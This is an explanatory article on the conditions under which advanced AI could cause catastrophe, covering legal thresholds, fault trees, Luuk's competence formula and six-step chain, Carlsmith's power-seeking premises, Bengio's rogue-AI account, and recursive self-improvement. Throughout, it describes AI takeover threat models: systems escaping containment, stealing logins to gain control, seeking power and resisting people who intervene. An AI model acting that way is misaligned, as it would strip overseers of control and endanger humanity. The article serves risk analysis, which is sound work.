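# The conditions under which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and how to detect them in advance

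## What counts as a catastrophe, a condition and a threshold

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that developing or using advanced AI systems causes harm on the scale of a whole society or the human species. The idea goes back at least to the mid-1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine able to design better machines. Researchers, AI companies and legislators now try to work out in advance what a system would have to know and be able to do to cause such harm, what would turn those abilities towards harm, and which safeguards would have to fail. They also look for measurements that would show these conditions approaching. Different writers use some of the key terms differently, including "catastrophe".

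### From recoverable disaster to extinction

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes that humanity cannot undo from disasters it can recover from. Human extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive, so a disaster that killed billions would not count as extinction if anyone survived. Irreversible collapse leaves people alive but permanently unable to rebuild a viable civilisation. A collapse could last for centuries and still be reversible, and recovery need not restore today's institutions or technology. Under permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and even prosperous, but they have lost any meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic means of regaining it. Handing decisions to machines does not count as permanent disempowerment while people can still challenge the decisions or take the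 authority back.

All three are usually called existential catastrophes, because each permanently destroys or drastically curtails humanity's potential. They can overlap, and they can develop gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts an abrupt AI takeover with harm that builds up through smaller, connected disruptions.

Definitions of catastrophe differ on whether humanity losing control of its own destiny counts as one. Barrett and Baum (2016) assume for the purposes of *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* that this loss is not in itself catastrophic, though they acknowledge that others may disagree. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definitions, a permanent loss of this kind can be classed with extinction. Two people can therefore agree on what would happen in a possible future and still disagree about whether it is a catastrophe.

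A short formula keeps severe harm apart from permanent harm. Sienicki and Sienicki write the probability of reaching an existential outcome by way of a large disaster as

*p* × (1 − *Q*)

where *p* is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe and *Q* is the probability that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes once the catastrophe has happened. If *p* were 10% and *Q* were 90% (invented figures), the result would be 1%. Evidence that AI could cause an enormous disaster bears on *p*. Anyone who predicts extinction also needs grounds for thinking that *Q* is low, and that is a heavy burden, because people live in widely scattered places, depend on infrastructure to different degrees and may adapt. The formula leaves out existential outcomes that involve no such disaster, such as slow disempowerment, so an estimate of the total has to include those separately.

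### The figures in the law

Legislators have set the bar far lower. California enacted Senate Bill 53, a law on the developers of the most heavily trained AI models, on 29 September 2025. Under the statute, of which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct:

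- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evasion of the control of the model's developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from the federal government's lawful activity, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

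The bill text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same figures, but it does not count a fall in share value as property damage. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The number 50 is a legislative choice, and an earlier version of the Californian bill set the figure at more than 100 people, according to an analysis from the California State Assembly.

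The legal threshold of fifty deaths is about one in 160 million of the people now alive. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at ten million deaths, which is 200,000 times higher, and even a disaster of that size would leave more than 99% of humanity alive. The single-incident rule also excludes gradual disempowerment from the legal definition, however far it went. A low threshold makes sense in a law that obliges companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, since reporting should not have to wait until millions have died. But a company that reports a "catastrophic risk" under these laws is not necessarily reporting a risk of extinction.

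### Conditions and risk factors

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it, and sufficient if the outcome always follows from it. Oxygen is necessary for an ordinary house fire but not sufficient, since most rooms contain oxygen and never burn. Oxygen, fuel and enough heat are sufficient together.

Removing a necessary condition prevents a catastrophe, but removing one condition from a sufficient set may leave other ways for it to happen. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) presents a chain of conditions as sufficient, but not necessary, for a fast AI catastrophe.

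A risk factor makes an outcome more likely but doesn't determine whether it happens. Smoking is a risk factor for lung cancer, though many smokers never develop it and some people who never smoked do. In Sotala's AI example, a disaster short of extinction could weaken institutions and make long-term planning harder, and another AI project might then go wrong more badly than it otherwise would have. Sienicki and Sienicki list several properties of AI systems that can raise the danger, including autonomy and access to outside systems, but warn that these are neither a universal checklist nor sufficient for catastrophe. For example, a person intent on harm can do a great deal of it with a system that has almost no autonomy.

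A boundary condition is a circumstance that separates the cases in which AI development ends in catastrophe from those in which it does not. Whether something is a boundary condition depends on what else is true. Suppose an AI system has found a way to shut down a national power grid, can reach the grid's network and is about to act. If the last switch needs a person with a physical key, and that person refuses to use it, the grid stays up. But the key would make no difference if no AI system could reach the network.

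### Steps that multiply and routes that add

Engineers use fault trees to track how conditions combine, for instance in the safety analysis of nuclear power plants. A fault tree has the unwanted outcome at the top and branches down into the events and conditions that could cause it. Logic gates join the branches. An AND gate requires everything directly below it to happen, while an OR gate requires only one of those things.

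Barrett and Baum drew a fault tree for a takeover by a superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Near the top, an AND gate joins six conditions, all of which must hold. An AI must be able to reach superintelligence by repeatedly improving itself, somebody must build the AI that starts this process, and containment must fail. Humans must also fail to make the AI's goals safe, the AI must not make them safe itself, and it must not be deterred from acting on them. Lower down, OR gates join alternatives. For example, the starting AI could have a novel design or be a digital copy of a human brain.

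A smaller, invented tree is enough to show the arithmetic:

- Months-long national blackout, if ANY of these routes is completed:
  - An AI system attacks the grid without instructions, if ALL of these happen:
    - it is able to find a serious flaw in the grid's software;
    - it gains access to the grid's network;
    - it exploits the flaw;
    - the operators fail to stop it in time.
  - Criminals use an AI system to attack the grid (four steps of its own, ALL needed).
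  - An AI system that runs the grid malfunctions (four steps of its own, ALL needed).

If each step has a 50% chance of happening once the steps before it have happened, the probability of completing one route is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6%, and the probability of not completing it is 93.75%. If the three routes are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9375 × 0.9375 × 0.9375, or about 82%, so the blackout has about an 18% chance. Adding the three routes' probabilities gives nearly 19%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts cases where more than one route is completed. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the general rule that a disaster that needs several conditions at once is at most as likely as the least likely of them, while a disaster that any one of several conditions could cause is at least as likely as the most likely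 of them.

Real routes are seldom independent. If the three routes shared their first three steps and differed only in the last, the total probability would drop from 18% to about 11%. Shared steps are also the best places to intervene. Blocking a step that every route needs lowers the total to zero, while blocking one of three independent routes lowers it only from 18% to about 12%.

Sotala warns against treating many routes to catastrophe as one story. He wrote that most discussion had followed a single plot, in which a research group builds a general AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics could fairly object that so many specific details made this story improbable, but that objection counts much less against catastrophe in general. An AI could come to act freely by escaping, but its makers could also release it under competitive pressure, or it could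 stay officially confined while giving advice so reliable that nobody dared to overrule it. Proving that escape is impossible would rule out only the first of these routes. Multiplying the probabilities of all three, as though each had to happen, would greatly underestimate the risk.

A long list of routes to catastrophe does not show that the total probability is high. The total can still be low if each route has a negligible chance, or if all of them depend on the same doubtful step, so each route needs its own evidence.

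Sometimes nobody knows which gate belongs in the tree. Barrett and Baum could not say whether safety measures built into a self-improving AI before launch would be enough, or whether developers would also need to take measures while it improved. If either set of measures is enough, both must fail before the AI's goals become unsafe. If each set has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of that is 25%. If the AI needs both sets, one failure is enough, and the chance rises to 75%. These percentages are again only illustrations. Barrett and Baum put no probabilities in their tree because they considered many of the values highly uncertain. Any precise figure for the total risk is therefore doubtful, because both the gates and the probabilities are uncertain.

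### Thresholds

A threshold is the level of a measured quantity at which a condition counts as met. Fifty deaths or injuries is a threshold of harm. The California statute also sets a threshold for which models it covers, at more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. It requires large developers to describe their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

The condition is a fact about the world, and the threshold is a number someone has chosen to represent it. A threshold can stop matching its condition over time. For example, Sotala points out that how much skill with biological weapons would make an AI a major risk depends on how good the world's defences are. A test score that marked the danger point one year may therefore be too high or too low a few years later. Some conditions can't be measured yet. Sienicki and Sienicki define the gap between what AI systems can do and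 people's capacity to govern them as one quantity minus the other, but concede that neither has an agreed scale.

### Intelligence, knowledge and control

Luuk uses three further words to describe what an AI system brings to any of these routes, each with a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. Intelligence is how efficiently a system picks out hypotheses that pass a test, given fixed knowledge and computing power. If two mechanics have the same manuals and the same half-hour to work out why a car won't start, the more intelligent mechanic is the one whose guesses about the fault are more often right.

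Knowledge is the relevant facts and procedures that the mechanic can use without running a new test or getting into anything locked. It includes the manual on the bench, but not the result of a test that nobody has run or the contents of the manufacturer's private database. A mechanic who broke into the database would gain control first, and then knowledge as a result.

Control is the set of actions the mechanic can carry out now, given the tools, the keys and the owner's permission. A brilliant mechanic without the keys may be unable to open the bonnet, while a teenager who has them can wreck the car without knowing how an engine works. Luuk gives the example of a leader of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state and does enormous harm with little understanding of economics or public health. Competence, the ability to produce large effects reliably, depends on all three.

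"Control" here means what the AI system can do, and "human oversight" means people's control over the system. Elsewhere, "control" often has the second meaning, as when the Californian statute refers to a model "evading the control" of its developer. An engineer who gives an AI agent the password to a company's payment system increases the agent's control and may also weaken human oversight.

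## How intelligence, knowledge and control combine to cause harm

Luuk puts intelligence, knowledge and control into one formula, which he calls the competence circuit. If *I* is intelligence, *K* is knowledge and *C* is control, a system's competence is

*IKC* + *KC* + *C*

where *IKC* means *I* × *K* × *C*. Each letter is a score between 0 and 1. The scores hold for one field and one type of goal, with fixed resources and a fixed period of time, so the same system could score high for finding flaws in software and low for running a laboratory. An intelligence of 1 means that the system is superintelligent for the task in hand, and any further gain would make no practical difference. A control of 1 is the most that physics and institutions allow. A knowledge of 1 is enough to make full use of whatever control the system has.

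The terms stand for three ways a system can affect the world. It can discover something new and act on it (*IKC*), follow a procedure someone has already worked out (*KC*), or simply use the access or authority it holds (*C*).

### The four axioms

Luuk chose this form to satisfy four axioms, or starting assumptions.

Knowledge limits what intelligence can achieve. In the third century BCE, Archimedes estimated π closely, worked out the law of the lever and came near to integral calculus, yet he did not discover relativity. Luuk argues that he was clever enough but lacked the necessary knowledge. He had no algebraic notation and no table of planetary observations like Tycho Brahe's, and the Michelson–Morley experiment on the speed of light was some two thousand years away. Luuk puts Archimedes at about 150 and Einstein at about 950 on an imaginary scale of discovery, where 0 is prehistoric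 knowledge and 1,000 is relativity. The example supports the axiom well enough, but an AI system starts much further along the scale than Archimedes did, because it can draw on much of what people have written since.

An agent with no control over the world, because it can neither act nor communicate, has almost no effect on it, however much the agent knows. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. Complete isolation is rare, though. Many people with the syndrome can still signal with their eyes, and an AI system on a sealed-off computer can still influence the operators who read its answers.

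An actor with enough control can have large effects without much understanding. Luuk's autocrat, for example, has only ordinary ability, but his police and officials carry out whatever he decides.

Know-how can substitute for intelligence. An agent with a good recipe or checklist, and permission to use it, can get reliable results without being clever. A school pupil who has learned calculus can find areas that Archimedes needed an original proof to find.

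These assumptions explain the formula's form. The *IKC* term falls to zero if either knowledge or control is missing. *KC* still contributes when intelligence is zero, and *C* still contributes when both intelligence and knowledge are zero.

### What the numbers give

Suppose a system scores 0.5 for intelligence, 0.5 for knowledge and 0.2 for control (invented figures). The three terms come to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, so its competence is 0.35. Doubling one score at a time gives these results:

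| Change | *I* | *K* | *C* | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Double intelligence | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Double knowledge | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Double control | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.70 |

Making the system superintelligent raises its competence by only a seventh, while doubling its control doubles its competence. The reason is in the algebra. Every term contains *C*, so the formula is the same as

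*C* × (1 + *K* + *IK*)

and doubling control doubles competence whatever the other scores are. Intelligence appears only at the end of the bracket. When it rises from 0 to 1, the bracket grows from 1 + *K* to 1 + 2*K*, and even with perfect knowledge that is only a rise from 2 to 3. Going from no intelligence at all to superintelligence can therefore never add more than half to a system's competence. Going from no knowledge to full knowledge at least doubles it and can triple it.

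So the formula assumes, rather than shows, that control matters more than intelligence. The four axioms don't require this assumption. Luuk says that any steadily rising function with zeros in the right places would work as the first term, and that he chose the plain product because it is the simplest. If the term were 10 × *I*² × *K* × *C* instead, all four axioms would still hold. The system in the table would then start at 0.55, and doubling its control would take it to 1.10, while doubling its intelligence would take it to 1.30. This version therefore ranks intelligence above control, the reverse of Luuk's order. There is no evidence that it is right, but Luuk offers no measurements of real systems to support his own version either.

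Doubling a score also represents a different amount of change for each factor. Going from 0.5 to 1 on intelligence means reaching superintelligence, while going from 0.2 to 0.4 on control might mean obtaining one more password. The scores are not fully independent, either. Luuk defines full knowledge as knowing enough to exploit the control a system has, so a system's knowledge score may fall when it gains control, much as an engineer who takes over a second power station has more to learn.

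A larger problem is that the formula describes a single moment, while a system may use greater intelligence to gain more control over time. If becoming superintelligent let the system in the table raise its control score from 0.2 to 0.4 through persuasion or hacking, its competence would rise from 0.35 to 0.80. By Luuk's accounting, 0.05 of that rise comes from intelligence and 0.40 from control, even though the system needed the intelligence to gain the control.

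Luuk calls the sum an accounting device, not a "calibrated quantitative law". He means it to keep the pathways separate and to help people judge which of them to restrict. It helps keep them separate because anyone assessing a system has to ask separately what the system could discover, which procedures it already has and what it can reach. But it can't be used to decide which pathway to restrict, because the ranking depends on the form of the equation. Luuk's case for restricting control therefore depends on his other arguments, about how long it takes to gain knowledge and access, which he also explores in a simulation.

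### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

The formula doesn't include the order of events, so Luuk adds a chain of six conditions, T1 to T6. They describe a fast catastrophe, which takes between minutes and a couple of weeks, rather than a slow one, which takes months to years. Intelligence, knowledge, control and competence each have a threshold, the level that is enough for the catastrophe in question.

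- T1: Somebody has started up a superintelligent system.
- T2: The system either knows enough at the outset (T2a) or does not (T2b).
- T3: If it does not, it acquires the missing knowledge quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b).
- T4: Once it knows enough, it gains enough control quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b).
- T5: Enough knowledge and enough control together make it competent to cause the catastrophe.
- T6: The system turns that competence to catastrophic ends quickly (T6a), eventually (T6b) or never (T6c).

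Luuk's Proposition 1 joins them:

T1 **and** (T2a **or** (T2b **and** T3a)) **and** T4a **and** T5 **and** T6a ⇒ fast catastrophic supremacy

He uses the term "catastrophic supremacy" for an outcome in which the system gains the power to reshape the world. An attack on a national power grid is a less extreme outcome, but it shows how the premises combine.

Under T1, a superintelligent system is in a data centre. It may already know the grid's software well enough to shut the grid down, perhaps because the manuals were in its training data. If not, T3a requires it to learn enough within days, for example by testing attacks on a copy of the software. The bracket in the proposition therefore means only that the system has the knowledge from the start or gets it soon afterwards.

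In T4a, a system that knows how to shut down the grid becomes able to do it, for instance by stealing an engineer's login. Independent approvals and physical keys can slow or stop the system at this point. T5 takes no extra time, because Luuk treats a system as competent as soon as it has both knowledge and control. The knowledge it needs depends on the machinery, since pressing a single button takes far less than performing several hundred operations in an exact order. Under T6a, the system uses its ability immediately.

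The chain also assumes that a system that has reached a threshold stays above it until the later steps are complete. If the operators change the stolen password before the system has learned what to do with it, the system loses the control it had gained before it acquires the knowledge, so it never has both at once.

Proposition 1 is close to true by definition. A fast catastrophe follows if enough knowledge and enough control arrive quickly, the two together are sufficient to cause it, and the system quickly misuses them. This doesn't establish how likely such a catastrophe is. Luuk thinks people disagree about a fast catastrophe because they find different links implausible. He usually considers T3a the weakest link when the missing knowledge is about the physical world.

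### A less intelligent system can qualify

T5 does not mention intelligence, so a system of modest intelligence meets it if it has enough knowledge and control. T1 is unnecessary to the proof, because the conclusion follows from the other conditions as Luuk writes them. Superintelligence only makes T3a and T4a easier to believe, since a more intelligent system should learn faster and get past barriers sooner. If a company had already given a mediocre system the knowledge and access, only T5 and T6a would be left to satisfy.

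Luuk's formula gives the same result. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 for knowledge and 0.8 for control. A system with exactly those scores and no intelligence has a competence of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. If 1.2 is enough for a catastrophe, then every system that meets both thresholds is dangerous. But a system with a control of 1 and a knowledge of only 0.2 is just as dangerous, because its competence is also 1.2, and T5 misses it because its knowledge is well below the threshold.

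A developer who argues that a system is safe because it is not very intelligent must therefore also show what the system knows and what it can access.

### Three routes through the chain

Luuk describes three typical routes to harm. In one, the dangerous machinery already exists, and only a narrow authorisation step separates the system from it. A nuclear arsenal would be an extreme example. The necessary knowledge is already available or easy to get, so the outcome depends on how quickly the system can get past the authorisation (T4a).

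Other catastrophes could happen entirely in software. A system trying to break into networks or manipulate financial markets may start with large gaps in its knowledge, but it can test its ideas at computer speed. Both T3a and T4a can then hold, and Luuk accepts that his argument for slow progress is weakest here.

The remaining route is physical invention, such as a new pathogen or a new material. Somebody has to make the invention, test it and wait for the results, so T3a fails and the fast catastrophe does not occur, however intelligent the system is.

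But physical invention fails as a route to catastrophe only within Luuk's time limit. A system that needs three years to develop something dangerous will still succeed if nobody stops it. A system might also combine routes, for example by stealing money online, which takes minutes, and spending it on laboratory work, which takes months.

### Why the chain is sufficient but not necessary

According to Luuk, a catastrophe could happen without his chain if an experiment accidentally set off a runaway process, or if the catastrophe took longer than a couple of weeks.

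Harm can also occur when one of the conditions is missing. Without T1, a less intelligent system may still have too much access. Without T3a or T4a, the same harm can happen slowly. Control comes after knowledge in the chain, but it can also come first. Luuk's autocrat has control from the day he takes office and may never acquire the knowledge. The chain also follows a single system, although several systems could together hold the necessary knowledge and control.

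If a government made T3a impossible everywhere, it would prevent every fast catastrophe that depends on a system quickly learning something new. But dangerous machinery that a system already knows how to use would remain.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Luuk's chain leaves open why a system would turn its competence to harm. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, puts that question at the centre. He is concerned with systems that have three properties:

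- They have advanced capabilities, which means that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.
- They plan, choosing actions in pursuit of objectives on the basis of a model of the world.
- They have strategic awareness, which means that their model shows with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining power over people.

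AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game of Go.

Carlsmith's argument has six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070:

1. it will be possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties;
2. people will have strong incentives to build and deploy them;
3. it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy;
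4. some deployed systems will seek power in this way with a high impact, say more than $1 trillion of damage in total;
5. the power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity;
6. this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the probability of the first premise at about 65% and of all six at about 5%, so if the first is true, the chance that the other five are also true is roughly 8%. In May 2022 he raised the 5% estimate to more than 10%. He describes his estimate as highly unstable.

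Carlsmith argues that power helps with almost any objective, so a system that plans well has a reason to gain it and keep it. He contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An AI system that doesn't seek power may also do a lot of damage, but the power it already has limits the harm, and it won't resist when people intervene. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to contain it before the harm became existential.

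Carlsmith's requirements are in some ways weaker than Luuk's. He doesn't require superintelligence, a fast take-off (a very rapid rise in AI ability), AI that improves itself, or one system that dominates the rest. Many systems of similar strength could compete and still leave people with no power. But he requires a much stronger end result, since his fifth premise calls for permanent disempowerment and Luuk's T5 calls only for the ability to cause a catastrophe.

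Carlsmith also explains where much of the control could come from. In Luuk's chain, the system converts its knowledge into control. On Carlsmith's second premise, people hand control over because a system that can design vaccines or win wars is too useful to leave switched off. If such a system also seeks power, that tendency helps satisfy both T4 and T6, because it leads the system to acquire control and then use it against anyone who tries to take it back.

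Carlsmith's fifth premise covers several steps at once, and Luuk's conditions help separate them. A system that seeks power still has to learn what it needs to know and overcome the obstacles it meets. Carlsmith agrees that its success is far from guaranteed. A system that outperforms every individual expert may still lose to a well-equipped organisation, and it may need trial and error in the real world before it can improve.

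Carlsmith's premises, like Luuk's, are sufficient but not necessary for catastrophe. The Alignment Newsletter calls his 5% estimate a lower bound because the six premises add a fair number of assumptions. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit every premise. A commenter on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* thought even that was far too confident, because it still implied a probability of well over 90% that no such disaster would happen by 2070.

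### Bengio's conditions for a rogue AI

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. His first hypothesis is that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine, because brains are biological machines. His second is that a computer with human-level learning abilities would generally surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read far more than any person. If both are true, he argues, somebody could build a superintelligent system that sets and pursues its own goals. Such a system is potentially rogue unless its goals guarantee that it will avoid harming humanity.

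Bengio claims only that people could build such a system and that it could do catastrophic harm. He says little about access. His definition assumes that the system can act on its goals, whereas Luuk treats how it gains that ability as half the problem.

Bengio and colleagues (2025) argue that dangerous agency requires three things at once. The first is intelligence, in which they include knowledge. The second is affordances, the ways a system can affect the world, which correspond closely to Luuk's control. Internet access greatly expands these, and Bengio and colleagues note that the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. The third is goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome to another. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A model that only predicts the next words of human text is not goal-directed, although developers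 usually make it so with further training.

Luuk's formula has no variable for goal-directedness, which enters only at T6. The formula therefore measures how large an effect a system could have, but not what it would aim to do. The two accounts also lead to different remedies. Luuk would mainly restrict control and knowledge, while Bengio and colleagues propose to keep the system's intelligence, minimize its affordances and remove its goals. Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate probabilities without any preference about what happened next.

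### Catastrophe without an agentic AI

People with harmful goals could misuse an AI system that has no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could ask a Scientist AI for help with a biological weapon or a propaganda campaign and then carry out the plan themselves. Someone could also turn it into an agent by writing a simple program that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carries out each answer and reports the results back. Together, the AI and the program would pursue the goal, even though the AI would only be answering questions. Bengio and colleagues propose a second AI to screen out dangerous answers, but say that technical measures cannot remove these risks without laws and international agreements.

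Carlsmith's argument requires the AI system itself to plan and to understand power, but people could also supply these abilities if the system lacked them. Governments and criminals already have both. An intelligence agency could choose targets and decide when to act and when to hide, while its AI system found software flaws and wrote deceptive messages. Bengio thinks the fastest route to a rogue AI also begins with a person who has the skill and means to build it and wants to destroy all or part of humanity.

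Luuk's formula shows how much two partners can gain from each other. Suppose an AI system scores 0.9 for intelligence and 0.9 for knowledge but only 0.05 for control, which gives it a competence of about 0.14. A corrupt official scores 0.5 for intelligence, 0.1 for knowledge and 0.6 for control, which gives 0.69. If the official acts on the system's advice, the pair combine the system's intelligence and knowledge with the official's control, and their competence is about 1.6, nearly twice the sum of their separate figures. The numbers are invented, but partners like these would also gain from each other under other formulas in which knowledge and control strengthen each other.

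When a person supplies the agency that an AI system lacks, the pair still have all the properties Carlsmith lists, but it matters in practice that the agency is in the person. A developer who tests the AI system alone and finds that it never seeks power has learned little about what the pair would do. In other respects, a human partner makes the danger easier to deal with. People have to pay for access, send instructions and make decisions at human speed, which gives the police and AI providers chances to notice them, and the law can also deter them.

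Carlsmith's main reason for worrying less about AI systems that do not seek power is that he expects people to contain them, because they won't resist. This reason is weaker when a system works with its human owner, who might well resist by hiding it, copying it or defending the building it runs in.

It is less clear that the result would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's premises do not cover this case, because they concern AI systems that humanity has lost control of. If someone used AI to seize power over everyone else, at least one person would still be in charge. Nearly everyone else would have lost all influence over the future, which comes very close to permanent disempowerment as Sienicki and Sienicki define it. But the loss would be permanent only if an heir, or the AI system itself, could keep the regime going after the ruler died.

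## When AI research by AI becomes self-sustaining

Luuk's first condition, T1, requires a superintelligent system. In Barrett and Baum's fault tree, an AI becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

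Good's conclusion does not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. Suppose every generation of AI is twice as good at research as the last, but each improvement takes four times as much work as the one before. Each generation then takes twice as long to arrive as the last, and progress slows even though AI does all the research. If each improvement took only 1.5 times as much work, each generation would arrive in three-quarters of the time, and progress would speed up.

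*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to Good and adds that progress may also stall when some other input runs short. AI developers have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data, which works only once (Tadepalli, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026).

Full automation of AI research is therefore not enough for acceleration, and it may not be necessary either, since progress could start to speed up while people still did part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues focus on self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. *What if automating AI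 R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase more loosely, to mean years of AI progress happening in months or less. Chan and Winter's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The condition for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues start from algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard falls. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700.

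This condition is built from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more fertiliser gives a farmer 0.4% more wheat, the elasticity of wheat with respect to fertiliser is 0.4.

Algorithmic efficiency affects its own future growth through two loops. In the direct loop, researchers build on existing algorithms but have fewer easy ideas left. The elasticity of this loop, *d*, is the percentage change in the amount of new improvement per year when efficiency rises by 1%. In older industries such as farming and semiconductors, *d* is well below 1.

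In the capability loop, better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. Each step has its own elasticity. A 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by *p*%, and a 1% rise in capability raises the yearly improvement by *q*%. The second step acts on the result of the first, so the strength of the loop is *p* × *q*. If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.8, a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, which raises the yearly improvement by 0.4%.

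Adding the two loops gives the total effect, and the acceleration is self-sustaining if

*d* + (*p* × *q*) > 1

The comparison is with 1 because a growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by the level already reached. When the level rises by 1%, the growth rate goes up only if the yearly improvement rises by more than 1%. If the yearly improvement rises by exactly 1%, the growth rate stays the same, and if it rises by less, the growth rate falls.

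The two invented cases below differ only in how much capable models help with research. In both, efficiency starts out growing at 10% a year.

| | Below 1 | Above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct loop (*d*) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Efficiency to capability (*p*) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Capability to new improvement (*q*) | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Capability loop (*p* × *q*) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Growth rate after efficiency has doubled once | 8.1% | 11.5% |
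| Growth rate after ten doublings | 1.3% | 40% |

When the sum is above 1, progress speeds up, but the change can be gradual. In the right-hand column, the first doubling of efficiency takes about six and a half years and the tenth takes just under two. These times depend heavily on the starting pace. If efficiency were tripling every year at first, which is close to some estimates of the present rate, the same sum of 1.2 would produce ten doublings in about three and a half years, compared with more than six under steady growth.

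The elasticities can also change, so an acceleration may be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and improving the same process further can save at most another $500,000. Larger savings require improving the other process. Some algorithms also have a limit on how much they can improve. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can never become more than twice as fast on that chip.

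Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate in narrow skills than in all skills. Models might improve rapidly at tasks with quick, clear tests, such as making training code run faster, while improving more slowly at most others. Because the capability loop requires only narrow skills, AI research could speed up with little immediate effect on the wider economy. However, a narrow system might also discover methods that make later systems better at everything.

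### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index so that they could put numbers into the condition. The research organisation Epoch AI compiles the index by combining models' results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. The method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. A high score does not guarantee that a model is good at real research, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the index has flaws.

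On this index, doubling the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount, so gaining one point would require roughly 15% more efficiency.

They also need the return to research, which is how much efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort. They assume efficiency tripled each year. Research effort, meaning staff and the chips used for experiments, also roughly tripled, so they set the return at 1. With that return, 15% more efficiency takes 15% more research effort. The loop can sustain itself only if a model that is one point better supplies that extra effort by making research at least 15% more productive.

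The algebra gives the same answer. Split *q* into *e*, the elasticity of new improvement to research effort, and *b*, the elasticity of research effort to capability. Subtracting *d* from both sides of the condition and dividing by 1 − *d* gives

[*e* ÷ (1 − *d*)] × *b* × *p* > 1

The part in square brackets is the return to research, so it already allows for ideas getting harder to find. With a return of 1 and a *p* of 6.5, *b* must be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. (The value of *p* is this high because of how Cunningham and colleagues convert index points into a quantity of capability. A different conversion would change *p* and *b* in opposite directions and leave their product the same.)

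The actual gain per point could be estimated only roughly. In early 2025 there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff later said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between the models, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold of 15%. Reaching the threshold would have required research to become more than nine times as productive over the same 16 points.

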